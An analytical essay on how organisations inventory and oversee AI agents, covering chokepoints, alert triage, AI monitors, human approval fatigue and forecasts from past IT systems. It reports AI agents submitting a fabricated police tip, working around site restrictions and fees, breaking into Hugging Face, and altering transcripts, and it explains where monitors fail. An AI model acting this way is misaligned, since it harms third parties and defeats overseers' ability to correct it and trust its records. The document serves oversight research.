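Both products find AI agents by looking where somebody expects them to be, but agents can easily run elsewhere. BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on building control planes, describes business units adopting agents from several vendors while employees build personal ones.

An employee can run an AI agent on a laptop and let it use the employee's own login. The company's email and file systems then record the agent's actions under the employee's name. Because the login is valid, the company needs another way to detect the agent, such as security software on the laptop that recognizes the program. If the company stops the agent by suspending the login, the employee can't work either.

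A company can also acquire an AI agent without installing anything. Suppose its payroll supplier adds one that answers employees' questions and corrects their records. It runs on the supplier's computers, and a payroll manager can switch it on in the settings. The agent will appear on the central list only if the supplier shares information about it and someone has set up a connector for it.

Other AI agents exist too briefly for scheduled searches to catch reliably. ServiceNow's *Exploring AI Agent Topology Mapping* describes software that searches supported clouds on a schedule. If the search runs once a day, it has about a 1.4% chance (20 ÷ 1,440 minutes) of catching an agent that lasts 20 minutes. Copying lists between products adds delay. Rencore's *ServiceNow AI Agent* describes a separate product that reads ServiceNow's list at most once a day. If the search and the reading each happen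 daily, an entry in the second product could be almost two days old.

A cloud platform may still list an agent's lasting definition, from which people start temporary copies. The registry would then correctly show one purchasing agent while 500 copies of it were running. That entry is enough to identify the agent's owner, but not to find the copy placing a bad order.

AI agents can also start other AI agents. If a registered agent starts five helpers and each of those starts five more, 31 agents are running, but the registry may list only the first. If the helpers use the first agent's credentials, withdrawing those credentials should stop them all. But if a helper has its own credentials, or passes part of the job to a supplier's AI agent, that agent may keep running after the organization stops the first one.

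BCG proposes checking AI agents at the company systems they try to use. This chokepoint approach works well against unregistered agents that lack recognized credentials, because the check stops them even if nobody knew they existed. It does much less about an agent running on an employee's laptop, because its requests carry the employee's valid login.

BCG also describes a global drug company that had hundreds of AI agents spread across its platforms and began a 12-month program to bring them under one system. The most important platforms were at first the most resistant to central control, much as the IRS's most sensitive offices kept their networks closed to the Tivoli team. BCG found that the lack of a central team with real authority caused the most friction, and it warns that a control plane separate from people's daily work becomes "shelfware". BCG earns money from such programs, so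 these warnings are more believable than its promises of faster development.

### Why the overall share is unknown

Companies try to measure coverage. A consultancy's slide about ServiceNow's product defines it as the number of AI assets in the inventory divided by the estimated total. That total is hard to estimate and, as with computers, an estimate that misses some AI agents makes coverage look higher than it is.

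Surveys of IT managers have the same problem. A manager who has a list of every AI agent in Copilot Studio but doesn't know what runs elsewhere can honestly answer yes to "Do you have an inventory of your AI agents?" Managers who give a percentage are estimating. Surveys by companies that sell inventory software deserve extra doubt, because a low number helps sell the product and the wording of a question can easily produce one. Forrester's poll, which found that 40% of vendors were receiving formal requests for a control plane, measured demand, and many of the customers making those requests may have had no inventory at all.

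The IRS's figures were more useful because auditors compared its lists with one another and with what had arrived. No known audit has done this for all the AI agents in a large organization. A company could start by comparing its registry with the login system's list of accounts and with the bills from its model suppliers. A bill for a million requests that no registered agent made would be good evidence that the registry is incomplete.

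### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic should be able to oversee its AI agents better than almost any customer can, since it trains the models and keeps transcripts of what they do in tests.

In one automated test, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude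 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A control plane that enforced those instructions perfectly might have let the tip through, unless someone had classed a false tip as destructive.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days. It told the police on October 7 according to most reports, or October 8 by its own account. The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never sent to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage only because a person or software on the police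 website's side had rejected it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups incidents into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. In one case, a model used access tokens from a local government's property map to query the map's server directly. In another, during a researcher's statistics project, a model got data from a state agency without paying the fee. Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's AI agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

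Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. In most of them, the model met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. In the case of the police tip, however, the model seems only to have been making up sample content for its task.

### What Anthropic could and could not see

The main problem was that nobody noticed these incidents when they happened, not a lack of records. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Anthropic found them by looking back at what its models had done, in a review that began in July.

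In an earlier search, Anthropic had difficulty even identifying which records to read. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed another set of transcripts, from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

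This was an inventory failure. Anthropic had the transcripts, but its search was incomplete because it relied on a partial list of the tests with internet access.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Because it was designed to find break-ins, it could have missed a false tip to the police even if the transcript was in the collection.

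These incidents are weak evidence of how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately gives its models strange tasks in tests, and a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a company that doesn't search. Most organizations have much simpler AI agents to oversee, but most also have fewer means of overseeing them. An ordinary customer can't retrain the model and may not have a full transcript of what an AI agent did inside a supplier's software.

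### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this step. Cutting the connection is a chokepoint that works without anyone recognizing a bad action, as long as every evaluation is cut off. However, it also prevents the company from testing its models on real websites, and a business can't use it on an AI agent whose job is to order laptops online.

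Anthropic also built tools to block these behaviors, and in its tests the tools blocked every case in the report. That is a fairly easy test, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. It is also changing its training, but said that training alone is not yet enough.

A separate system was already running by the end of August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This stops an agent much more completely than Block in Agent 365 does. It might not have caught the police tip, though, because that test was supposed to use real web pages and the model had not escaped the test environment.

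Anthropic, a developer with unusual access to its own systems, has also concluded that it needs central management, and is moving its internal AI agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment". This gives it control of the computers on which the agents run, which puts it in a stronger position than if it only read reports from agents running elsewhere. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for outside verification.

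### AI agents that outsiders can't recognize

The police had no easy way to know that an AI model had sent the tip. The form did not require a name, and nothing in the text showed that the sender was an AI.

Some commercial AI agents are also hard to recognize. The AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT, records what developers disclose about their products. Its entry for ServiceNow has no information on how the company's AI agents are identified to the people they deal with. When the agents visit a website, they send the same label as all other ServiceNow software, so the site's owner can't use it to distinguish them. Customers can set who may use an agent and what data it may read, but according to the entry, it is unclear what safeguards operate in the background. Safeguards may exist that aren't publicly documented, but a buyer would have to rely on the vendor to confirm them.

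Microsoft gives AI agents identities within its own system, but these don't solve this problem for websites outside it. Forrester's 2026 review of standards found no mature standard for an identity that an AI agent keeps across systems. Even with one, a website's operator would have to request the identity and decide how to treat agents without it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this oversight. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, assess people's credit or form part of a medical device. Developers must design these systems to record events automatically, and both developers and the organizations using them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A person must be able to override the system's output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Organizations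 that use the systems must assign their oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents and classifies them by what they do. An agent that ranks job applicants will normally be covered, while one that orders laptops will not. The Act also doesn't require a company to list all its agents, so a company could keep perfect logs for three high-risk systems without knowing how many other agents it was running.

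A company could also satisfy a rule that someone must approve each agent action and still have nobody really checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask for permission before each action, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of the requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The more worrying finding was that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

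In response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, the White House's AI task force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorized behavior by their AI agents and cooperate with law enforcement. Cross reported that the task force called this "not optional". But a company can disclose only what it has noticed. Immediate disclosure would have informed the Philadelphia police nine days sooner, but the tip would still have gone unnoticed for the 72 days before that.

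## Can AI do the watching that people could not?

Anthropic had a record of the false police tip for 72 days before anyone noticed it. An AI model could read such records as they arrive. Anthropic has already used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, far more than its staff could have read. The frameworks and early SIEMs had no AI model to read their records, which is the strongest reason to expect central oversight of AI agents to work better than they did.

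### How a language model sorts an alert

Older software for sorting alerts follows a fixed procedure. It scores every alert on the same features or groups it with related events, and it can't search for more information. A language model with access to a SIEM can choose each search based on the results of the last one.

Suppose a SIEM raises an alert because an employee's account downloaded 5,000 files at 2 a.m. New York time. The model searches for the account's other activity that night and finds a login from Singapore. It checks the company's travel system, which shows that the employee is in Singapore, where it is the middle of the afternoon. Then it checks whether the files belong to the employee's project. If everything fits, the model closes the alert and records why. Otherwise, it passes the alert and the evidence to an analyst.

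Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they often needed this kind of local knowledge to dismiss an alert. A model can look it up in seconds, but only if somebody has recorded it. The networking team that installed a noisy tool without telling the analysts beside them may not have recorded the installation either.

The model also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive one from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The system should pass an alert to a person if the probability of an attack is at least:

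cost of a needless investigation / (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the system should pass on any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being a real attack, even one that is 90% likely to be harmless. A serious breach can easily cost 1,000 times as much as ten minutes of an analyst's time, and at that ratio the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

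The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the raw scores from detection software often aren't. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule on a public dataset with simulated analysts. Those who waited for a score of 70% before escalating missed significantly more attacks, but the test can't show how real analysts would behave.

### Five designs missed many attack alerts, and a sixth missed few

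Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. They gave AI systems 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time, and each system had to search the logs for anything else it needed. The alerts were a test set rather than a SOC's daily work, and an attack had caused 225 of them.

They first tried five common ways of organizing a model's work. The simplest made a few searches and gave a verdict. Others kept searching as they found more, took a majority vote among several investigations, or reviewed their own conclusions. All five used the same model, and each missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

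One reason was that the systems took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. When their searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Operators make much the same mistake when they trust a console that shows no faults because its monitor has stopped.

Asking a model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One system that reviewed its verdicts corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into errors. Another, which wrote questions to check its own verdicts, corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. They often reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of finding more. The systems also searched no more before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody may ever look at a closed alert again.

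Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One AI agent plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, while another runs the searches. A third, working in a separate context, looks for evidence against the verdict. A fourth acts as judge, can order another round, and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, which implies that it wrongly sent them about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. A small model with downloadable weights did nearly as well in the same setup, so this kind of review may not need an expensive model.

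But the test was easier than those figures suggest. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all the others would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, though an analyst would not have known in advance which rules to pick. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning, and only two concerned an intruder gaining extra privileges.

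A company can also miss some alerts and still catch the attack, because an analyst who received one good alert from this intruder could have searched for the rest. So neither the 40% nor the 3.1% measures how many break-ins a company would miss.

Evidence from working security operations centers (SOCs) is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies of AI alert screening by how realistic their tests were. Only a small subset had field evidence, which included some work by members of the survey's own team and a randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot that they classed with vendor and preprint evidence. Studies that link related alerts into a single attack relied overwhelmingly on public datasets or simulations. They found comparatively little evidence that the more sophisticated systems stay effective under the pressures of a real SOC.

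### AI that monitors AI agents

AI agents are in some ways easier to review than intruders. A company can keep the instructions it gave an agent and a full transcript of the agent's work, and a language model can read both.

OpenAI does this with its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes as it works. The other three are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

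Cost is a good reason to put a cheap layer first. If a language model charged one cent to review an action, reviewing a million actions a day would cost $10,000. If a probe checked the actions first and passed on only 1,010 of them, the language model would cost about $10 a day. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of safety research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described similar combinations by January 2026. The companies designed those systems to catch people misusing a model, for example to make weapons or hack computers, so the results are weak evidence about models that misbehave on their own.

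A monitor also has to follow a whole task, since each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result the user would not have approved. OpenAI learned this from a model built to work alone for very long periods, and paused access after the model took unwanted actions during limited internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitor OpenAI then built, which reads the entire run so far. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

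OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. It rated all the misses low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

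This monitor does most of what the older systems could not, because it interprets the task, acts while the task is running and prompts someone who knows what the task was for. But that person also wants the work finished and may press "continue" too quickly.

None of this helps where the monitor isn't running. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team "more than a day" before the break-in. But OpenAI had not been running it on that test, and OpenAI made the estimate itself, already knowing what had happened. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review for METR, found gaps in what OpenAI's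 monitoring covered in July.

Monitoring could also become harder as models change. Much of it depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Astra is hard to monitor*, quotes OpenAI as saying it takes "very seriously" a decline in its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra. If later models showed similar declines, OpenAI expected that it would soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehavior. Probes are one possible replacement because they don't depend on what the model writes.

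### People approve almost everything

Many companies rely on a simpler safeguard and require an AI agent to ask a person before it acts. The danger is automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully after it has usually been right. Ndichu and colleagues describe something similar in security operations centers, where analysts facing a steady stream of weak alerts start skimming by severity label and relying too heavily on the tool's scores.

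The best figures on this come from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people read the requests, by paying 1,053 people to work with Claude Code and inserting a dangerous command into the requests they saw. According to the website Hyrax, 143 of them, or 13.6%, stopped it. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but that wouldn't explain why they got worse during the session. The decline is consistent with the earlier experiment with malicious emails.

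Users behave differently when Claude shows them a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of these plans. Some of those rejections are probably about quality more than safety. Still, people seem to read requests that are rare and describe something they care about, so a company would do better to ask its staff about a few important decisions than about every command.

Experience changes how people supervise. New users let Claude work without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises to more than 40% as they gain experience, according to a summary of Anthropic's research posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the same research, reports that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that the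 rise in sessions without approvals is not simply complacency.

Many experienced users, then, still pay attention, but they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise a programming tool while sitting in front of it, but it is much less useful for an AI agent that handles refunds overnight. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. Claude provides some of the oversight itself, since on the most complex tasks it stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

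### An AI that approves the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who were tired of constant permission requests had two ways to avoid them. They could confine Claude to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but then they had to configure each new ability. Or they could turn the requests off, which is unsafe in most situations. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks actions in the user's place.

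In the test with paid workers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic then made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, but large enterprises still have to turn it on.

Other tests had worse results. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's figures for the first version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use and missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 ambiguous requests in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

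The miss rate ranges from 11% to 81%, and the choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. A planted command is plainly dangerous, but the right answer in an ambiguous case depends on what the user meant, and two careful people might disagree. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but it suggests that the classifier is weakest on ambiguous cases, where a company would most want a second opinion.

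Anthropic warned that the first version was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, but careful review is hard to get. A company that rejects the AI approver because it misses 17% of overeager actions may instead rely on an employee who misses more than 86% of dangerous commands, as measured in a separate Anthropic test.

Harmful actions are so rare that most blocks would still be mistakes. In the earlier example of a company whose AI agents carry out a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, the first version would correctly block about eight actions and wrongly block 4,000. That may be fine if each wrongful block delays an AI agent by a few seconds while it tries something else. But 4,000 blocks a day would be far too many for people to investigate.

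### What a second reviewer changes

Putting one reviewer after another helps with this problem. The monitor in the earlier example detected 99% of harmful actions and raised about 1,010 alerts a day, of which 10 were true. Suppose an AI reviewer now investigates every alert before a person sees it. The new precision is:

precision = (true alerts × share kept) / (true alerts × share kept + false alerts × share let through)

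In its test, AIDA let through 96.9% of the attack alerts and about 1.2% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 9.6 true alerts and 11.7 false ones would reach people each day, so the share of true alerts would rise from 1% to 45%. People would need under four hours to review them instead of 168.

But more harmful actions get through, because both stages must now flag an action for it to be caught. The combined detection rate is 0.99 × 0.969, or about 96%, so the company misses 0.4 harmful actions a day instead of 0.1, or roughly 150 a year instead of 37.

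| Second reviewer | Alerts reaching people each day | Precision | Harmful actions missed each day | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 1% | 0.1 | 168 hours |
| Misses 3.1%, lets through 1.2% of false alerts | 21 | 45% | 0.4 | 4 hours |
| Misses 3.1%, lets through 10% of false alerts | 110 | 9% | 0.4 | 18 hours |
| Misses 40.4%, lets through 1.2% of false alerts | 18 | 33% | 4.1 | 3 hours |

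The last row is the most dangerous because a company that judged the reviewer by how much work it saved would choose it. Staff would have the shortest queue in the table, and a third of their alerts would be real, but four of the ten harmful actions would go unnoticed every day.

Without a second reviewer, the company would miss the fewest harmful actions, but only if people read all 1,010 alerts properly. If they had time for only a tenth of them, chosen at random, they would find one harmful action a day on average. The better AI reviewers would pass on nearly ten a day, in a queue short enough for people to read. People may also judge those alerts better, as the 2012 training experiment suggested.

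Higher precision also makes it easier to justify stopping an AI agent automatically. At 45% precision, automatic stops are worthwhile if a correct stop prevents more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a wrongful one causes, down from 99 times. This removes much of the reason Target and others had for turning off automatic responses, which matters when an agent can finish a harmful task in only ten minutes.

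AIDA's rates probably won't carry over unchanged. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in its test but only 1% of the alerts here, and the harmless actions that a good monitor wrongly flags may be the ones a second reviewer is most likely to misjudge too. If the reviewer let through 10% of these false alarms, people would have 110 alerts a day at 9% precision, which is still far fewer than 1,010.

### Finding out what the reviewer missed

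Spot checks would be a slow way to catch a bad reviewer. At AIDA's rates, a reviewer would close about 989 alerts a day and wrongly close a true one roughly once every three days. Someone who reread 20 randomly chosen closed alerts a day would find such a mistake about once every five months.

A company can learn faster by planting harmful actions that it has made safe, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the reviewer missed 40 of 100 planted actions, the company would know within a day that something was wrong. But people can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of. Anthropic had not thought to rule out submitting forms before its model sent the false tip.

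Errors that the monitor and the AI agent share would be especially hard to find this way. Suppose an AI agent deletes customer records because it misread an ambiguous instruction. A monitor built on the same model may misread the instruction the same way and not flag the deletion. If half of the ten harmful actions each day came from such misreadings, and the monitor caught only a fifth of those, its detection rate would fall from 99% to about 60%. These numbers are invented, and the real overlap could be much smaller.

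The alert study is somewhat reassuring. Tsegai and colleagues used the same underlying model in AIDA as in the five weaker designs, but it did much better in AIDA, where a separate agent challenged each verdict without seeing the investigator's context. Some errors that look like limits of the model may therefore come from asking it to reconsider its own argument. But those systems were judging somebody else's activity rather than the actions of a near-copy of their own model. A monitor from another developer might share fewer of the agents' errors, though developers train their models on similar text, and the company would have to let that developer's model read its AI agents' records.

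### What still depends on the organization

AI reviewers can't check records they never receive. If a fifth of the company's AI agents are missing from its inventory and cause a fifth of the harm, the two-stage system receives records of eight of the ten harmful actions each day and catches 7.7. Replacing both reviewers with perfect ones would raise that to eight, while connecting the missing agents would raise it to 9.6. The company should therefore spend money on completing the inventory before it spends more on better reviewers.

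The records that do arrive can be unreliable. In the Hugging Face incident, as Henry recounts, METR found that the AI agents had successfully altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed better alterations. A company therefore needs some records that its AI agents can't edit, such as the payment system's own log of the refunds it issued.

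AI could help write missing connectors and search for unlisted AI agents, but it can't give the security team authority over another department's systems. A good alert also doesn't stop an attack by itself. An AI reviewer could have added to Target's "malware.binary" alert that the program was on a server where it didn't belong and was preparing to send data to an unfamiliar address. That alert would have been much harder to dismiss, but somebody at Target would still have needed permission to disconnect the server on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, during the holiday shopping season.

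## Which past systems are the right comparison for AI agents?

AI can do much of the reading that overwhelmed older central systems, but a company still has to connect its AI agents to the center and give someone the power to stop them. Frameworks and SIEMs often failed at these steps. Other central systems from the same decades did better, including the login directories that check employees' passwords and the software that manages company phones. A forecast for AI agents depends heavily on which of these systems the agents resemble.

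### Forecasting from similar cases

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes two ways to forecast how long a project will take. The internal approach is to study the plan and think about what could go wrong. It tends to produce optimistic answers, because each problem looks unlikely by itself. If a building project has ten possible delays, each independent and with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The external approach is to ignore the details and look at how long similar projects took.

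Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a high school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

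Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for applying the external approach. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the range of their results, and places the new project within that range. The British government decided in 2004 to use it for large transport projects. Rail projects had cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, so a planner with a $1 billion estimate for a rail project would start by expecting about $1.45 billion.

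Rail planners have decades of cost records, but the evidence on central IT management consists of a disputed Gartner estimate, a few audits and a lot of anecdotes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding projects with valid data as the hardest and slowest part of reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg adds that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies.

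A forecaster usually knows something about the particular case as well. Kahneman and Tversky combined the two kinds of knowledge like this:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions and results, which is 0 if the predictions were useless and 1 if they were perfect. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and r is 0.6. The forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

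As an invented example, suppose an IT director expects to have 95% of a company's AI agents under central control in two years, and r for such predictions is 0.3. If similar systems reached 40% on average, the forecast is 40 + 0.3 × 55 = 56.5%. If they reached 80%, it is 84.5%. The choice of class matters much more than the director's opinion, because switching classes moves the forecast by 28 points, while lowering the director's prediction from 95% to 75% moves it by only six.

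Any such forecast also needs a wide range. Kahneman and Tversky cite a review of many studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the ranges typically missed it more than 25% of the time. By their formula, a correlation of 0.3 justifies a range only about 5% narrower than the range for the whole class.

### Two very different records

The best figures for comparing classes of central system come from US government agencies, because they installed several classes at once. GAO's *Federal Information Security* lists how many of 23 civilian agencies met each of ten security targets in fiscal year 2018. GAO later counted how many had met the 2023 targets for logging and endpoint detection (security software on individual computers).

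| Past system | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise management frameworks | Complete and in use after three years, from Gartner's estimate | 10–40% of packages |
| Central security logging | Top required level by August 2023 | 3 of 23 agencies |
| Endpoint detection | At least 80% of computers by August 2023 | 16 of 23 agencies |
| Strong login | All users with special access, fiscal 2018 | 18 of 23 agencies |
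| Mobile device management | At least 95% of devices, fiscal 2018 | 19 of 23 agencies |

We should expect most organizations to fail at overseeing AI agents if the right comparison is frameworks and logging, and to succeed if it is the other three.

Part of the gap comes from different passing thresholds. An agency could pass on endpoint detection with 80% of its computers covered, but one agency that had finished 98% of the work for basic logging scored zero. Buyers also judged frameworks against a very ambitious promise. The IRS's Tivoli installation reached 82% of computers in a given week in 2005, which would have met the endpoint detection target.

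### How the better systems work

A login directory is a central list of accounts and what each one may use. When an employee signs in to an office PC, the PC checks the password with the directory's server, and file stores and email rely on that check. A new employee can't do much without an account, so somebody requests one right away. Disabling a departing employee's account locks them out of every system that relies on the directory, although sessions already open may last a while.

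Directories are worse at removing old accounts than at adding new ones, because people complain quickly about a missing account but an old one inconveniences nobody. Accounts left inactive for years hampered the IRS's search for computers that Tivoli had missed.

Mobile device management usually depends on employees wanting company email on their phones. The mail server blocks a phone until its owner enrolls it. Enrollment lets the company require a passcode and erase the phone if the owner loses it.

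In principle, cloud providers have the most complete control. A customer can start a server only through the provider's software, which first checks the customer's identity and permissions. The provider also bills for each server, so it needs a full list. But no known audit measures how much of a large customer's computing these systems cover, and their good reputation rests mostly on their design. A provider can list every server in an account without knowing what the programs on them are doing. A department with a credit card can also open a separate account that the company's IT staff don't know about.

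Endpoint detection software, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon, records activity on a computer, looks for signs of attack and can often act on them. All 23 agencies had begun installing it by August 2023, a little over two years after a presidential order required them to.

Deploying endpoint software has gone less well across the government than within single agencies. CISA wants access to every agency's endpoint detection so that it can hunt for intruders across the government. By March 2025, according to GAO, it had full access at five large agencies and partial access at another five. It had no authority to make the others join, whereas an agency can order its own staff to install a program.

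CISA's monitoring program has since made progress. In June 2026 its manager, Matt House, said it had finished helping agencies deploy endpoint detection and had brought every agency onto its central dashboard, according to MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*. Reaching this point took nearly 14 years. House was describing his own program, and finishing that help doesn't necessarily mean every computer is covered.

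### Does the chokepoint explain the difference?

An obvious explanation is that login, company email and a cloud provider's ordering system are chokepoints that people must go through, whereas staff had to add management frameworks to machines that already worked without them. A management agent could stop without the computer's user noticing, but when login fails, users tell the help desk within minutes. Chokepoints therefore get repaired because people need them, and their inventories grow whenever someone new wants access.

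GAO's fiscal 2018 figures allow a rough test because they cover different systems at the same agencies. An average of 17 agencies met each of three targets for access that a person or device needs: 19 for erasing lost phones, 18 for strong login by users with special access, and 14 for strong login to the most valuable systems. An average of 12.7 met each of three targets that are mainly about monitoring: 16 for detecting unauthorized hardware, 15 for tracking access centrally, and 7 for detecting and preventing intrusions.

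This fits the explanation, but the results for two other targets don't. Only ten agencies had brought 95% of their software under an approved list, even though the list is a chokepoint, since the computer checks each program before running it. All 23 met a target for defenses against data theft, which probably involve a good deal of monitoring. If we count the approved list as a chokepoint and the data-theft target as monitoring, both groups average 15.25 agencies per target.

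The targets also vary in difficulty. To meet the intrusion target, an agency had to check all its email for forged senders and satisfy several other requirements, so the low score may have little to do with monitoring in general. And the agencies reported these figures themselves. The test therefore supports the chokepoint explanation only weakly, if at all.

Chokepoints are probably easiest to run when the list of what to let through is short and somebody already maintains it. A login directory needs a list of employees, which the payroll office already keeps, while an approved software list has to cover every legitimate program and keep up with every update. For AI agents, checking who is asking resembles login, while checking whether each action is acceptable resembles the software list.

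Endpoint detection doesn't fit the chokepoint explanation well either. Like Tivoli, it is added to computers that work without it. But it does a narrower job and needs to support only a few operating systems, and the agencies were directly ordered to install it. A central system can apparently spread without a chokepoint if it requires little of the machines and someone has the authority to require its use.

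Login has failed as a chokepoint when users still had another way in. ExecutiveGov described an older White House scorecard on which most agencies had issued login cards, but only 2% of employees at 12 of the 24 agencies used them to get into their systems. Presumably their passwords still worked. Monitoring was further along on the same scorecard, with 18 agencies meeting the target of monitoring 90% of their devices.

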